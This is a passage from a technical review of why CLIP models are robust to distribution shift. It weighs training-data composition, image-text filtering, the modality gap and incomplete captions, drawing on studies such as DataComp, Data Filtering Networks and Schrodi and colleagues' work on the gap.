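acc₁ = Φ( k ρ₁ cos(θ₁, θ) )  and  acc₂ = Φ( k ρ₂ cos(θ₂, θ) )

Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how cleanly the classes separate in each test set. The factor k covers the amount of training data, its noise and the training algorithm. It is the same in both formulas, so it cancels when one inverts Φ and divides:

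Φ⁻¹(acc₂) / Φ⁻¹(acc₁) = ρ₂ cos(θ₂, θ) / ( ρ₁ cos(θ₁, θ) )

More data or a better algorithm therefore moves a model along a line, and only training data with a different θ changes the slope. Suppose the two test sets are equally clean and their directions are 60° apart. A source 10° from the standard test's direction, toward the shifted test's, gives a slope of 0.65, while one at 25° gives 0.90. An equal mixture of the two, if their signals are equally strong, lies at 17.5° and gives 0.77. A slope of 1 would mean no loss under shift, so the mixture is less robust than the 25° source alone.

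### Removing images that resemble the test

A large web dataset may contain images very similar to those in the test sets, in which case a high score would be weak evidence of robustness. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of only 0.04% of them.

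They started with a deduplicated version of LAION with about 200 million pairs and measured similarity by the cosine between image embeddings from an existing CLIP model. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. They also added ImageNet's training images. The resulting training set was no closer to the test images than ImageNet is.

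For ImageNet-Sketch, this meant removing 8.3 million images, which lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same standard accuracy would score about 14%, so CLIP kept an advantage of roughly 30 points. For ImageNet-R, removing 5.7 million images lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

This procedure removed a sketch of a dog if it was too similar to a test sketch, but left many sketches of other animals and objects. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, later estimated that renditions, such as drawings, paintings and graphics, still made up at least 6.4% of a training set pruned for all the test sets. To try to remove them all, they labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers on 13,000 of them, and set the threshold so that 98% of the images selected from a validation set were correct.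 This yielded 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets.

Three CLIP models, each trained on 57 million pairs, show how much the renditions matter:

| Training data | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

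When the training data contains no renditions, accuracy on renditions falls by more than half. The ratio between a model trained only on photographs and one trained on an equally large random sample stayed steady as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million pairs. But on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the photograph-only model had as much effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data.

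The 2024 experiment therefore narrows the claim that diverse data makes CLIP robust. Training on varied photographs helps a model handle photographs from a new source, but most of its success with drawings comes from having seen drawings in training. The 2024 experiment also changes how to interpret the 30-point advantage in the 2023 experiment, where the training data still contained millions of renditions.

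### Small budgets and larger collections

If the source of the images matters more than their number, a small, well-chosen dataset should make a model fairly robust. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, using 100 ImageNet classes and images from ImageNet, Flickr and the wider web. They scored models by average accuracy on four shifted test sets. Unlike effective robustness, this measure does not correct for a model's accuracy on the standard test set.

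An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million of these images averaged 70% under shift, comparable to OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. A ResNet-50 trained on about 1.2 million images from the mixed sources scored 90.8% on the standard test and 65.5% under shift, while one trained on a similar number from ImageNet alone scored 95.6% and 50.5%. When Feuer and colleagues trained contrastive models and ordinary classifiers on the same data, the contrastive models were no more robust, and at the larger sizes they were less robust.

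The same paper disputes the idea that data is almost the only influence. VGG-16 and the newer VOLO-D5, both trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, scored 25% and 55% on sketches. VOLO-D5's higher standard accuracy does not explain the whole gain. Fang and colleagues had relied on a linear trend among earlier networks, which some newer architectures do not follow.

These controlled experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used between half a million and 200 million pairs, whereas developers now train on billions. Comparisons of already trained models cover larger training sets. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2023), Tu, Deng and Gedeon included 51 zero-shot CLIP models trained on 80 million to 2 billion pairs. For each visual factor, such as pose or texture, models trained on different-sized subsets of LAION followed one trend and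 models trained on OpenAI's private data followed another. LAION models were more robust to unusual shapes, and OpenAI's to unusual backgrounds and poses. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) also links the choice of training data to bias in vision-language encoders.

### The reply from the alignment side

Defenders of the alignment view can answer that none of these experiments varied embedding alignment while holding the data fixed. ImageNet-Captions held the images fixed but changed the form of supervision. The later studies mostly changed the images, and the captions changed with them.

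When renditions are removed from the training data, the image encoder has little chance to learn what a drawn dog looks like. The model also loses the captions that would have placed drawn dogs near the word "dog". Either loss could explain the fall in accuracy. To tell them apart, one could fit a classifier directly to the encoder's features for labelled drawings, bypassing the text encoder. If that classifier did well, the encoder would have learned to represent drawings, and the problem would lie in matching them to text.

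One part of the ImageNet-Captions study comes closer to a test of alignment. Fang and colleagues kept the images but replaced every caption with a template naming the correct class, such as "A photo of a dog". ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 50.5%, so images lay nearest the right class text far more often. The ordinary classifier trained on the same images had slightly lower standard accuracy, at 48.7%, but did better on every shifted set:

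| Training text | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class templates, contrastive | 50.5% | 39.6% | 17.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| Class labels, ordinary classifier | 48.7% | 40.2% | 21.5% | 10.8% | 15.7% |

Better semantic alignment with the class names raised accuracy by 19 points without adding effective robustness. The test is imperfect because replacing the captions with templates also removed everything else the captions mentioned. Fang and colleagues also did not measure the modality gap or the alignment score, so the result is not direct evidence about embedding geometry.

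Both views could also hold, depending on how robustness is measured. If closer alignment improved standard and shifted accuracy along the usual line relating the two, it would add no effective robustness, although users would see fewer mistakes on sketches. In the template experiment, accuracy on sketches rose from 2.7% to 7.5%. The data experiments also do not test the narrower claim by Chowers and colleagues, which concerns noise in the text embeddings rather than new kinds of image.

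### Filters that select matching pairs

Choosing better data often means choosing pairs whose text matches the image. Web pages supply billions of images with text attached, but much of that text is a file name, an advertisement or a caption for something else. Dataset builders usually filter these pairs by using an existing CLIP model to compute the cosine similarity between each image and its text, then discarding every pair below a threshold.

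LAION-400M includes only image-caption pairs with a similarity score of at least 0.3. A photograph of a beach captioned "sunset over the bay" might score 0.32 and be kept, while the same photograph captioned "IMG_2043" might score 0.15 and be removed. The LAION data in the experiments above had therefore already been filtered for image-text alignment, so the two explanations overlap in one of the field's standard datasets.

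The filter can only detect matches that its own model can detect. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found that CLIP models cannot distinguish "left of" from "right of" in captions, so CLIP scores cannot reliably filter out captions that reverse them.

A data filtering network is a model trained to filter training data. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) judged each filter by the accuracy of a new CLIP model trained on the pairs it kept. A filter's own ImageNet accuracy predicted this poorly, and one filter with ImageNet accuracy 30% lower than OpenAI's models selected equally good data. The quality of the filter's training data mattered much more, and replacing even a small part of it with unfiltered web pairs made the filter much worse.

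The best filter in "Data Filtering Networks" was trained on 357 million image-text pairs whose captions people had checked, then fine-tuned on ImageNet and two captioned image datasets, MS COCO and Flickr30k. The filter scored 12.8 billion web pairs, and the top 15% became the dataset DFN-2B.

*Data Filtering Networks* also tested whether a filter needs to look at the text. Using the same 12 million clean pairs, it trained one filter to recognise images typical of that collection and another to score how well an image and its text match. Each filter then selected training data from 128 million web pairs. Models trained on the selected pairs scored 21.8% on ImageNet with the image filter and 28.9% with the matching filter, compared with 17.6% without filtering. Although matching text clearly helps standard accuracy, the paper calls alignment a weak proxy for dataset quality.

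A more recent reconstruction, in *Filter Like You Test* (2025), replaced the private collection with public data. A filter trained on the 12 million public pairs led to 29.7% accuracy on ImageNet. Fine-tuning the filter on ImageNet, MS COCO and Flickr30k raised this to 34.2%, not far below the original filter's 37.1% at the same scale.

### What filtering does to accuracy under shift

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) lets researchers compare filters fairly. They all select from the same pool of image-text pairs from the web and train the same model with the same amount of computation, so only the selected data differs. The table gives results for a pool of 1.28 billion pairs, with accuracy under distribution shift averaged over six test sets.

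The last column uses their figures to estimate roughly how accurate a model trained on unfiltered data would be under distribution shift if it had the same ImageNet accuracy. The estimate comes from a straight line on the logit scale through their unfiltered models for this pool and for one ten times larger.

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Shifted sets | Expected on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
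| None | 1.28 billion | 45.9% | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| Caption contains an ImageNet class name | 317 million | 56.1% | 46.5% | 46.2% |
| Image resembles ImageNet images | 293 million | 57.2% | 45.4% | 47.2% |
| CLIP score in the top 30% | 384 million | 57.8% | 47.4% | 47.7% |
| Image resemblance and CLIP score | 140 million | 63.1% | 50.8% | 52.4% |

Filtering by CLIP score raises shifted accuracy by almost 10 points, a large practical gain. But the higher ImageNet accuracy predicts nearly all of that gain, so effective robustness relative to unfiltered data barely changes. With the pool of 12.8 billion pairs, the same line predicts shifted accuracy of 65.4% for the CLIP-score filter, and the measured accuracy is 65.5%. The calculation is approximate because one of the six test sets is ImageNet-A, whose results do not follow a straight line.

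The CLIP-score model does 2 points better under shift than the image-filter model, although their ImageNet accuracy is almost the same. A more likely explanation than alignment is that selecting images for their resemblance to ImageNet narrows the training data and reduces robustness somewhat, since the caption filter, which doesn't use the image, also lands on the line.

Nguyen and colleagues had given a theoretical reason to expect more from filtering. In their linear model, selecting examples that agree with a more robust classifier yields a slope between those of the unfiltered data and the classifier. They noted that this applies to LAION only if OpenAI's CLIP is more robust than a model trained on unfiltered web data. The DataComp figures suggest that the difference is small. OpenAI's data gives 75.5% on ImageNet and 64.9% under shift, only 0.4 points above the 64.5% predicted by the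 line through the unfiltered models. Filtering with CLIP should therefore add little robustness.

Data filtering networks follow a similar pattern. When the filter was fine-tuned on ImageNet and the two captioned collections, the model trained on the filtered data improved from 62.4% to 67.8% on ImageNet and from 50.8% to 54.0% under shift. The line predicts a rise of about 5 points under shift, but the measured rise was 3.2. Fine-tuning the filter still worked better than adding ImageNet's images to the training data, which greatly improved results on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 but did not help on ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R. The fine-tuned filter improved results on all five because the model still learned from varied web images.

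These results favour the view that training data decides effective robustness, but matching text still contributes substantially to accuracy on both standard and shifted images. The results cannot fully separate the influence of the data from that of matching text, because discarding a pair removes an image as well as a caption. Keeping every image and rewriting only the captions would separate them better.

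## The case that incomplete captions are the underlying cause

In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on the same 100,000 Flickr images, using either the titles that users had posted or captions generated by BLIP, an image-captioning model. Linear classifiers fitted to the models' image features averaged 34.7% accuracy over twelve other datasets when the models had been trained on the original titles, and 54.8% when they had been trained on the BLIP captions.

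People who post photographs rarely describe what a viewer can already see, so their captions contain less information than the images. If Schrodi and colleagues are right that this imbalance causes both the modality gap and the bias towards objects, weak alignment is largely a result of incomplete captions.

### When captions help

Santurkar and colleagues mainly asked whether captions teach an image encoder more than images alone do. They compared CLIP with SimCLR, using the same images, image encoder and image alterations for both. On MS COCO, whose annotators had to describe the important parts of each picture, SimCLR's features averaged 56.0% over the twelve datasets and CLIP's averaged 57.5%. Each COCO image has five captions, and drawing one at random at each training step raised CLIP's average to 61.3%.

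Captions did harm when there was too little data. CLIP did worse than SimCLR when trained on fewer than about 50,000 pairs from COCO, 200,000 from Conceptual Captions (web images with cleaned-up descriptions) or 500,000 from Flickr. Above those sizes CLIP did better, and SimCLR did not catch up even with extra images. One pair from COCO was about as useful as two from Conceptual Captions or five from Flickr.

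To study omission by itself, they generated captions from COCO's object labels. Captions naming every object gave 59.2%, and captions naming a random subset gave 57.7%. Drawing from five incomplete captions per image raised the average to 59.3%, so several partial descriptions made up for the lack of a full one.

These scores measure image features, because each test fits a new classifier to labelled images. They don't measure how well images match texts or how well a model handles distribution shift. BLIP had also been trained on many more captioned images, so the rewritten captions brought in outside knowledge.

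### Four accounts of the gap

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the network's state before training. A deep network with random weights maps very different inputs to vectors that point in nearly the same direction. In an untrained ResNet, the output vectors for two images had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, and the effect persisted with random noise as input. The network's non-linear steps cause this. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the opposite vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Liang and colleagues prove that a random layer of this kind very probably brings two vectors closer in direction, and many layers squeeze all the outputs into a narrow cone.

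Each set of random weights confines an encoder's embeddings to a different narrow cone, so CLIP's image and text embeddings start out apart. Liang and colleagues argue that the contrastive loss then preserves this separation, because moving the two sets of embeddings closer together after training raises the loss.

Chowers and colleagues accept the separate cones and work out how training changes them. The gradient pulls each caption towards its own image with strength 1 and pushes it away from the images with a total strength of (1 + S)/2, where S is the sum of the caption's probabilities given each image in the batch. Captions nearest the images have S above 1, so the push is stronger, while for distant captions the pull is stronger. In the first stage of training, all the captions therefore end up at about the same position along the gap, and so do all the images.

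The second stage begins when each image picks out its own caption, which makes S equal to 1 for every caption. If the images are at position a along the gap and the captions at position b, the net force on a caption in that direction is proportional to

(a − b) − (a − b)(1 + S)/2

which is zero when S = 1. Training continues to align the embeddings in other directions, but the gap stays as it is.

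Both accounts require the embeddings to start in two separate clusters. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, removed this initial separation. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, gave both encoders the same 2,048 pictures, and shifted one set of embeddings so that the two sets began in the same place. After training, the means of the two sets were only 0.06 apart, but a linear classifier identified which encoder had produced each embedding with 100% accuracy. They conclude that the loss creates a "contrastive gap", which they attribute to embeddings filling only a small part of a high-dimensional space, since CLIP's loss never pushes images away from other images. When they trained a three-dimensional CLIP on 1,000 real image-caption pairs, the gap closed.

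Schrodi and colleagues repeated the experiment with identical starting weights in both encoders. They then added a version with missing information by randomly cropping the second copy of the picture half the time.

| Training pairs | Distance between means at the start | Distance after training |
|---|---|---|
| Identical images (Fahim and colleagues) | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Identical images (Schrodi and colleagues) | 0.00 | 0.058 |
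| Second image cropped half of the time | 0.00 | 0.265 |

A gap can therefore form without separate cones, and it grows much larger when one side lacks information. But 0.265 is only about a third of the 0.82 gap measured in CLIP, and the small gap between identical images shows that missing information is not the only cause.

Chowers and colleagues found evidence that information imbalance isn't necessary for a gap. In their simulations, every point had an exact partner with no information missing, but a gap remained after training when the points started in two tight, separate clusters. Schrodi and colleagues trained a small model on pictures of digits that also started with a large gap, but training closed it when the captions were complete. Starting with separate clusters can apparently preserve a gap, but doesn't always do so.

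Mismatched pairs can leave a gap between images and captions even when the loss is as low as possible. Schrodi and colleagues placed two images and two captions on a circle, mismatched a third of the training pairs, and searched for the arrangement with the lowest loss. The two images ended up 42° apart, each 84° from its own caption and 126° from the other one. The distance between the image mean and the caption mean was about 1.2. The lowest-loss arrangement places every image on top of its caption only when the pairs match perfectly.

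### Why the image encoder favours the usual object

An image encoder produces its embedding without access to the caption. A photograph of a dog might come with "a dog", "my brown dog" or "dog on a wet lawn", and a single vector has to be similar to all of them. Nearly every caption for such a picture would mention the dog, but few would mention its colour, so a large colour component raises the similarity to those few and lowers it for the rest. The encoder therefore gets the best average similarity by using most of the embedding to represent the dog.

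A toy calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an image shows one object with five attributes, and each of these six facts has its own embedding direction, orthogonal to the others. Each caption names the object and a random subset of the attributes, and its embedding weights every named fact equally. The best image embedding then points in the direction of the average of all possible caption embeddings.

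| Attributes named in each caption | Object's share of the image embedding | Share of each attribute | Highest possible average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 83% | 3% | 0.77 |
| 3 of 5 | 36% | 13% | 0.84 |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 17% | 1.00 |

Each share is a fraction of the embedding's squared length. Every row uses the same picture with a different caption. The text encoder receives the caption as input, so this uncertainty doesn't affect it, but training can still raise the average similarity by giving attributes less weight in the text embeddings. Halving their weight in the first row raises the highest possible cosine similarity from 0.77 to 0.92.

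### From uncertainty to a gap

Schrodi and colleagues derive the gap from the same limit on similarity. When true pairs cannot become more similar, the loss can fall further only if mismatched pairs become less similar, which happens when all the images move away from all the texts. This step is incomplete, because lowering every cosine by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

Their second argument, about uncertainty, is stronger. Suppose every image has a component g along the gap direction and every text has −g. Because each embedding has length 1, the rest of it has length √(1 − g²). If c is the cosine between the remaining parts of an image and a text, their full cosine is

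(1 − g²)c − g²

The constant −g² cancels in the loss, but the factor 1 − g² shrinks the differences between captions, just as a higher temperature would. For a gap of 0.82, g is 0.41 and the differences shrink by 17%, which is equivalent to raising CLIP's temperature from 0.010 to 0.012. A wider gap therefore makes the model less confident, which lowers the loss when a vague caption could fit several images. Unlike the temperature, which is one number for the whole model, the embeddings can adjust confidence image by image.

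To test this, Schrodi and colleagues trained a CLIP model on CC12M, a dataset of about 12 million image-text pairs from the web, and then fine-tuned it on captions cut to a quarter of their length. They let the temperature change in one run and froze it in the other. Both models reached a similar level of uncertainty, but the gap widened much more in the one with the frozen temperature. They therefore describe the gap as a feature that gives training some flexibility, though they do not claim that it causes the change in uncertainty.

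### Measuring object bias

Researchers had inferred a bias towards objects from CLIP's poor results on attributes, but attributes may simply be harder to recognise. Schrodi and colleagues instead measure how much a shared object or a shared attribute affects the similarity between two images:

MOAD = ½ · mean over objects (s⁺ − s⁻) − ½ · mean over attributes (s⁺ − s⁻)

MOAD (Matching Object Attribute Distance) compares how well a model's image embeddings separate objects with how well they separate attributes. For each object, s⁺ is the average cosine similarity between images that both show it, and s⁻ is the average between images that show it and images that don't. The attribute terms work the same way. MOAD is the average s⁺ − s⁻ for objects minus the average s⁺ − s⁻ for attributes, divided by two. If s⁺ and s⁻ average 0.70 and 0.40 for objects and 0.52 and 0.48 for attributes, MOAD is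 (0.30 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.13. A positive value means a bias towards objects, and most of the 98 released models examined had one.

Attribute words appear more often than object words in the captions of LAION-2B, a web dataset of about two billion image-text pairs. Schrodi and colleagues argue that a model's bias depends instead on how often captions mention something when it is in the picture. They tested this with synthetic images of handwritten digits that vary in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. They trained five models, one for each factor, with captions that always named that factor, and each model became biased towards it.

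In another test, the digit served as the object, and every caption included it. When captions included each attribute only 20% to 70% of the time, so that every word was equally common in the dataset, MOAD for images was between 0.34 and 0.41, depending on embedding size. When captions included every attribute, it fell to between 0.14 and 0.22. Omission therefore explains much of the bias, but not all. Perhaps the rest arises because there are ten digits, while most attributes have only two or three values.

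It is less clear that object bias does any harm. Schrodi and colleagues found no clear relation between MOAD and accuracy on attributes among the released models. Models that recognised objects well generally recognised attributes well too.

### Longer and shorter captions

In the main digit experiment, Schrodi and colleagues varied the number of attributes in the captions from one to five. A full caption might read "5-large-yellow-no swelling-fracture-thinning" and a short one "5-large". The images always varied in all five attributes. For each setting, they trained small CLIP models from three random starts. As the captions named more attributes, the gap and the object bias shrank and accuracy rose. The image encoder was more biased than the text encoder, as one would expect if the bias arises because the image encoder has no access to the caption.

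The test on real photographs used three ResNet-50 CLIP models trained on CC12M. One model saw full captions, one saw a random half of each caption, and one saw a random quarter, always as an unbroken run of words. The model with full captions had the smallest gap relative to the spread of its embeddings and was clearly better at retrieval than the model with half captions.

This shows that worse captions widen the gap, but not how much the gap would narrow with better ones. Even the full captions in CC12M leave out most of the picture, and cutting a caption can also make it ungrammatical or misleading.

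Results from filtering are evidence against this explanation. Schrodi and colleagues measured the gap in models trained on DataComp's pools of web pairs. For the pool of 1.28 billion pairs, selecting pairs by CLIP score reduced the distance between the means on MS COCO from 0.898 to 0.800. In the DataComp results above, the same kind of filter raised accuracy but hardly changed effective robustness, so the smaller gap did not bring extra robustness. The gap also depends on the amount of training. Without filtering, the distance was 0.733 for the smallest pool and 0.875 for the largest, although the captions came from the same source.

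### Why detailed captions could help under distribution shift

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, connect captions to robustness without involving the gap. They analyse linear encoders and a simplified contrastive loss, for which the similarity between an image and a text is approximately

similarity ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ wⱼ

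Here uᵢ is the strength of feature i in the image, wⱼ is the strength of feature j in the text, and Cᵢⱼ measures how strongly the two go together in the training pairs.

Suppose a model has to distinguish cows from camels. An animal's appearance score averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with a variance of 1. The background scores +1 for grass and −1 for sand. In training, nearly all cows are on grass and nearly all camels are on sand. If captions describe each animal's appearance, the weight on appearance is 1² + 1 = 2, and the weight on background is 1. A slightly unusual cow on sand, with an appearance score of 0.7, gets a total of 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 for "cow", so the model labels it correctly.

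If the captions say only "cow" or "camel", the variation in appearance no longer counts and its weight falls to 1. The same animal then scores 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, so the model classifies it as a camel.

Xue and colleagues call the mechanism intra-class contrasting. To match "a shaggy brown cow" with the right photograph, a model has to tell one cow from another, and it can't use the grass to do so when both cows stand on it. In this setting, they prove that a contrastive model with detailed captions classifies at least 81% of test images correctly when animals and backgrounds vary independently, while an ordinary classifier gets at most two-thirds right. For animals on the unexpected background, the contrastive model gets about 69% right and the ordinary classifier at most one-third. With captions that only name the animal, the contrastive model does no better than chance on those images.

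Their other mechanism, inter-class feature sharing, lets a model learn about one class from images of other classes. For example, every training image labelled "tree" might show green leaves, while bare trees appear behind wolves and ski slopes. An ordinary classifier doesn't learn from the bare trees what trees can look like, because those images have other labels. A contrastive model can learn from the images' captions that trees need not be green.

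In an example with 100 pairs of opposite classes, greenness is twice as strong a feature as tree shape, and incidental features appear at half strength in other classes' images. Leaving out a common factor of 1/100, the theory gives tree shape a weight of 1 + 99 × 0.5² = 25.75 and greenness a weight of 2. A bare tree has a shape score of 1 and a greenness score of −2, so its score for "tree" is 25.75 − 4 = 21.75, against 14.9 for the nearest rival. If trees never appeared in other classes' images, the score for "tree" would be 1 − 4 = −3, and the opposite class would have the highest score, +3.

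The captions have to mention these incidental features. In this example, the model classifies every test image correctly if captions mention the features more than 44% of the time. If captions mention them less often, it classifies at most half of the images correctly. The threshold is this sharp because the model is simple, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

In an experiment with digits on coloured backgrounds, Xue and colleagues found that captions had to specify the digit for contrastive training to be more robust than ordinary classification. Specifying the exact shade of the background made little difference. On MS COCO and Conceptual Captions, replacing the captions with class labels reduced robustness to shifted versions of ImageNet, as did removing comparisons between pairs of the same class from the loss. The test with class labels trained only a small network on top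 of frozen, pretrained encoders, so it is weaker evidence about training from scratch.

Xue and colleagues present their theory as a correction to Fang and colleagues, who found that captions contribute little to robustness beyond the images they bring in. But the two sets of results conflict less than this suggests. Fang and colleagues used Flickr text, which usually names the class but may describe little else, and templates that only name the class. The theory predicts little or no benefit from either. It shows that detailed captions could add robustness, but not that they account for much of the robustness of models trained on ordinary web text.

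### When leaving things out helps

In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that incomplete captions can make a model more robust. They distinguish facts that captions leave out from facts that captions get wrong, as when a caption calls a black cat red. They prove that, with unlimited data and sufficiently flexible encoders, contrastive training keeps the facts that captions report reliably and discards the rest. The proof sets the size of the embedding to the number of reliable facts, so the embedding has no room for other facts.

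Whether this loss is good depends on which facts disappear. A general-purpose model needs to keep as many facts as possible. But if backgrounds differ between training and use, captions that never mention backgrounds should produce embeddings that ignore them.

Cai and colleagues tested the theorem on photographs of objects that vary in colour, shape, size, camera height and background. A classifier could recover a factor well from the image embedding when captions named it reliably, but not at all when captions omitted it or usually misreported it. In a simulation where two of ten factors changed at test time, leaving those two out of the text improved results under the shift.

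They also looked at a released model trained on LAION-400M. On average, the dataset's captions mention a given colour 2.16% of the time and a given type of object 1.63%, but a given kind of photo editing only 0.01%. The model did well on animals and objects and much worse on emotions and personal traits, which captions seldom mention. This fits the theory, but emotions and traits are also harder to judge from a photograph.

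The theory of Xue and colleagues gives a reason for doubt. In the cow example, the weight on background depends on how often grass in the image occurs with "cow" in the caption, so deleting the word "grass" doesn't change it. Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that encoders extract every shared fact exactly and can therefore recognise a cow without using the grass. A real encoder that can't identify the animal with certainty can still use the background as a clue. In Cai and colleagues' own simulations, omitted factors remained partly predictable when they were correlated with factors that the text included.

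Real embeddings also retain more than the theorem allows. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found that image embeddings contain left-right arrangements that captions could not retrieve. Accuracy stayed at chance even when every training caption included a spatial relation. Incomplete captions therefore cannot fully explain weak semantic alignment.

### Treating a caption as a partial description

Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Text as Partial Constraint*, change the training objective to allow for incomplete captions. Their method uses several captions per image and separates what they share from what only some of them mention. With tₖ for the embedding of caption k and K for the number of captions, the shared core c and the disagreement u are

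c = Σₖ tₖ / ‖Σₖ tₖ‖  and  u = (1/K) Σₖ (1 − (tₖ·c)²)

Two captions 60° apart are each 30° from the core, so u is 1 − cos² 30° = 0.25. The method aligns the image with the core and raises the temperature in proportion to u, here by 25%, so that vague descriptions produce less confident matches. It also penalises any similarity between the image and the residual, which is the part of each caption at right angles to the core. Since users supply only one text at a time, a small linear layer learns to predict the core from a single caption.

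The penalty follows from a bound on the worst caption. Let a be the cosine between the image and the core, b the length of the image's component along the caption-specific directions, and ρ the largest residual a caption may have. The lowest possible similarity is then

a√(1 − ρ²) − ρb

With a = 0.30 and ρ = 0.5, reducing b from 0.20 to 0.05 raises this minimum from 0.16 to 0.23. On real captions, ordinary CLIP fine-tuning raised the average squared similarity between images and residuals from about 0.049 to 0.071, while the new method lowered it to 0.040. Search rankings also varied less between captions of the same image.

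Yu and colleagues report large gains in robustness to adversarial attacks:

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | 14 datasets, clean | 14 datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 74.90% | 0.00% | 73.08% | 0.01% |
| TeCoA, trained on attacked images | 80.00% | 61.74% | 61.56% | 43.26% |
| Core-residual alignment | 81.42% | 64.05% | 76.19% | 52.03% |

These gains are hard to attribute to the treatment of captions. The stated objective does not limit how far a tiny change in the pixels can move an image embedding. Standard CLIP scores zero on attacked ImageNet images, but removing any one component lowered accuracy on them by at most 3.1 points. The paper also gives two attack strengths, a maximum pixel change of 2/255 beside the results and 4/255 in the description of the tests.

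The 14 datasets include sketches and other renditions, but the average combines them with medical, satellite and other images. The 3-point gain in clean accuracy over standard CLIP therefore does not measure effective robustness.

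## Does closing the gap after training improve accuracy?

Moving a trained model's image and text embeddings closer together needs no retraining, so it is an easy way to test whether the modality gap limits accuracy. Small shifts have sometimes raised accuracy, but in several of those cases they widened the gap. Closing the whole gap with a plain shift usually lowers accuracy, because the shift favours some classes over others regardless of what the image shows.

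### Shifting images and texts towards each other

Liang and colleagues tested accuracy with the same shift they had used to study the loss. For an image embedding x, a text embedding y and the gap vector Δ, the shifted embeddings are

x′ = (x − λΔ) / ‖x − λΔ‖  and  y′ = (y + λΔ) / ‖y + λΔ‖

The number λ sets the strength of the shift. At λ = 0.5 the two means meet, apart from the effect of rescaling, and a negative λ widens the gap. The experiment used a separate gap vector for each dataset, rather than the 0.82 gap from MS COCO, and covered a range of shifts on one CLIP model.

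| Dataset | Original gap | Best gap found | Direction of the best change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.13% | 90.81% | Wider |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.58% | 67.37% | Narrower |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 54.10% | 56.45% | Narrower |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.89% | 53.96% | Wider |
| Hateful Memes | 58.00% | 58.11% | Wider |

The figures for Hateful Memes measure how well the model ranks hateful memes above harmless ones, and guessing would score 50%. The gains on that dataset and on the house numbers dataset are too small to mean much. On the other three datasets, a chi-squared test gave p-values below 0.01. But each result is the best of many shifts, and the test does not correct for that selection.

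It is also hard to explain why a wider gap works better on some datasets and a narrower one on others. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both consist of small photographs of everyday things, yet accuracy improved with a wider gap on one and a narrower gap on the other. On the face photographs that Liang and colleagues used to test for bias, almost closing the gap lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 56.0%.

Chowers and colleagues moved only the text embeddings along the gap vector and found no consistent pattern either. Models did better on ImageNet with a slightly wider gap, while caption search on MS COCO worked best with the gap unchanged.

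### Comparing 98 models

Another approach is to compare released models and see whether those with smaller gaps do better. The distance between the means is a poor measure for this, because one model may spread its embeddings over much of the sphere and another may crowd them into a small part of it. The same distance is then a small separation in the first model and a large one in the second. Schrodi and colleagues therefore define a relative modality gap:

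RMG = P / (W + P)

Here P is the average distance between an image and its own caption, and W is the average distance between two different images or two different captions. Each distance is (1 − cosine)/2, so it runs from 0 to 1. The measure is 0 when every image coincides with its caption.

Figures from different CLIP models give a rough estimate of the relative gap. If the average cosine similarity is 0.22 between an image and its caption, 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two texts, then P is 0.39, W is 0.255 and the relative gap is about 0.60. A value above 0.5 means that an image is, on average, further from its own caption than two unrelated images or captions are from each other.

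Schrodi and colleagues measured the gap in 98 models and tested them on ImageNet and on caption search in MS COCO. Where the gap was related to performance at all, models with a wider gap did slightly better. Model size mattered more. Among models trained on more than 140 million image-text pairs, size had a rank correlation of 0.62 with ImageNet accuracy.

A factor such as model size could both widen the gap and raise accuracy, which would hide any harm from the gap itself. Schrodi and colleagues report that the relation between gap and accuracy reverses once they control for such factors, and call the gap "a problem worth fighting". However, their analysis held the training dataset fixed, but not model size or embedding size. Across five datasets and two tasks, seven of the ten correlations for the relative gap were negative, meaning that a smaller gap went with better performance.

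These correlations are weak evidence, because each group contained only 7 to 20 models. Three of the ten were statistically significant, two negative and one positive. When the gap was measured as the distance between the means, two correlations were significant, one positive and one negative.

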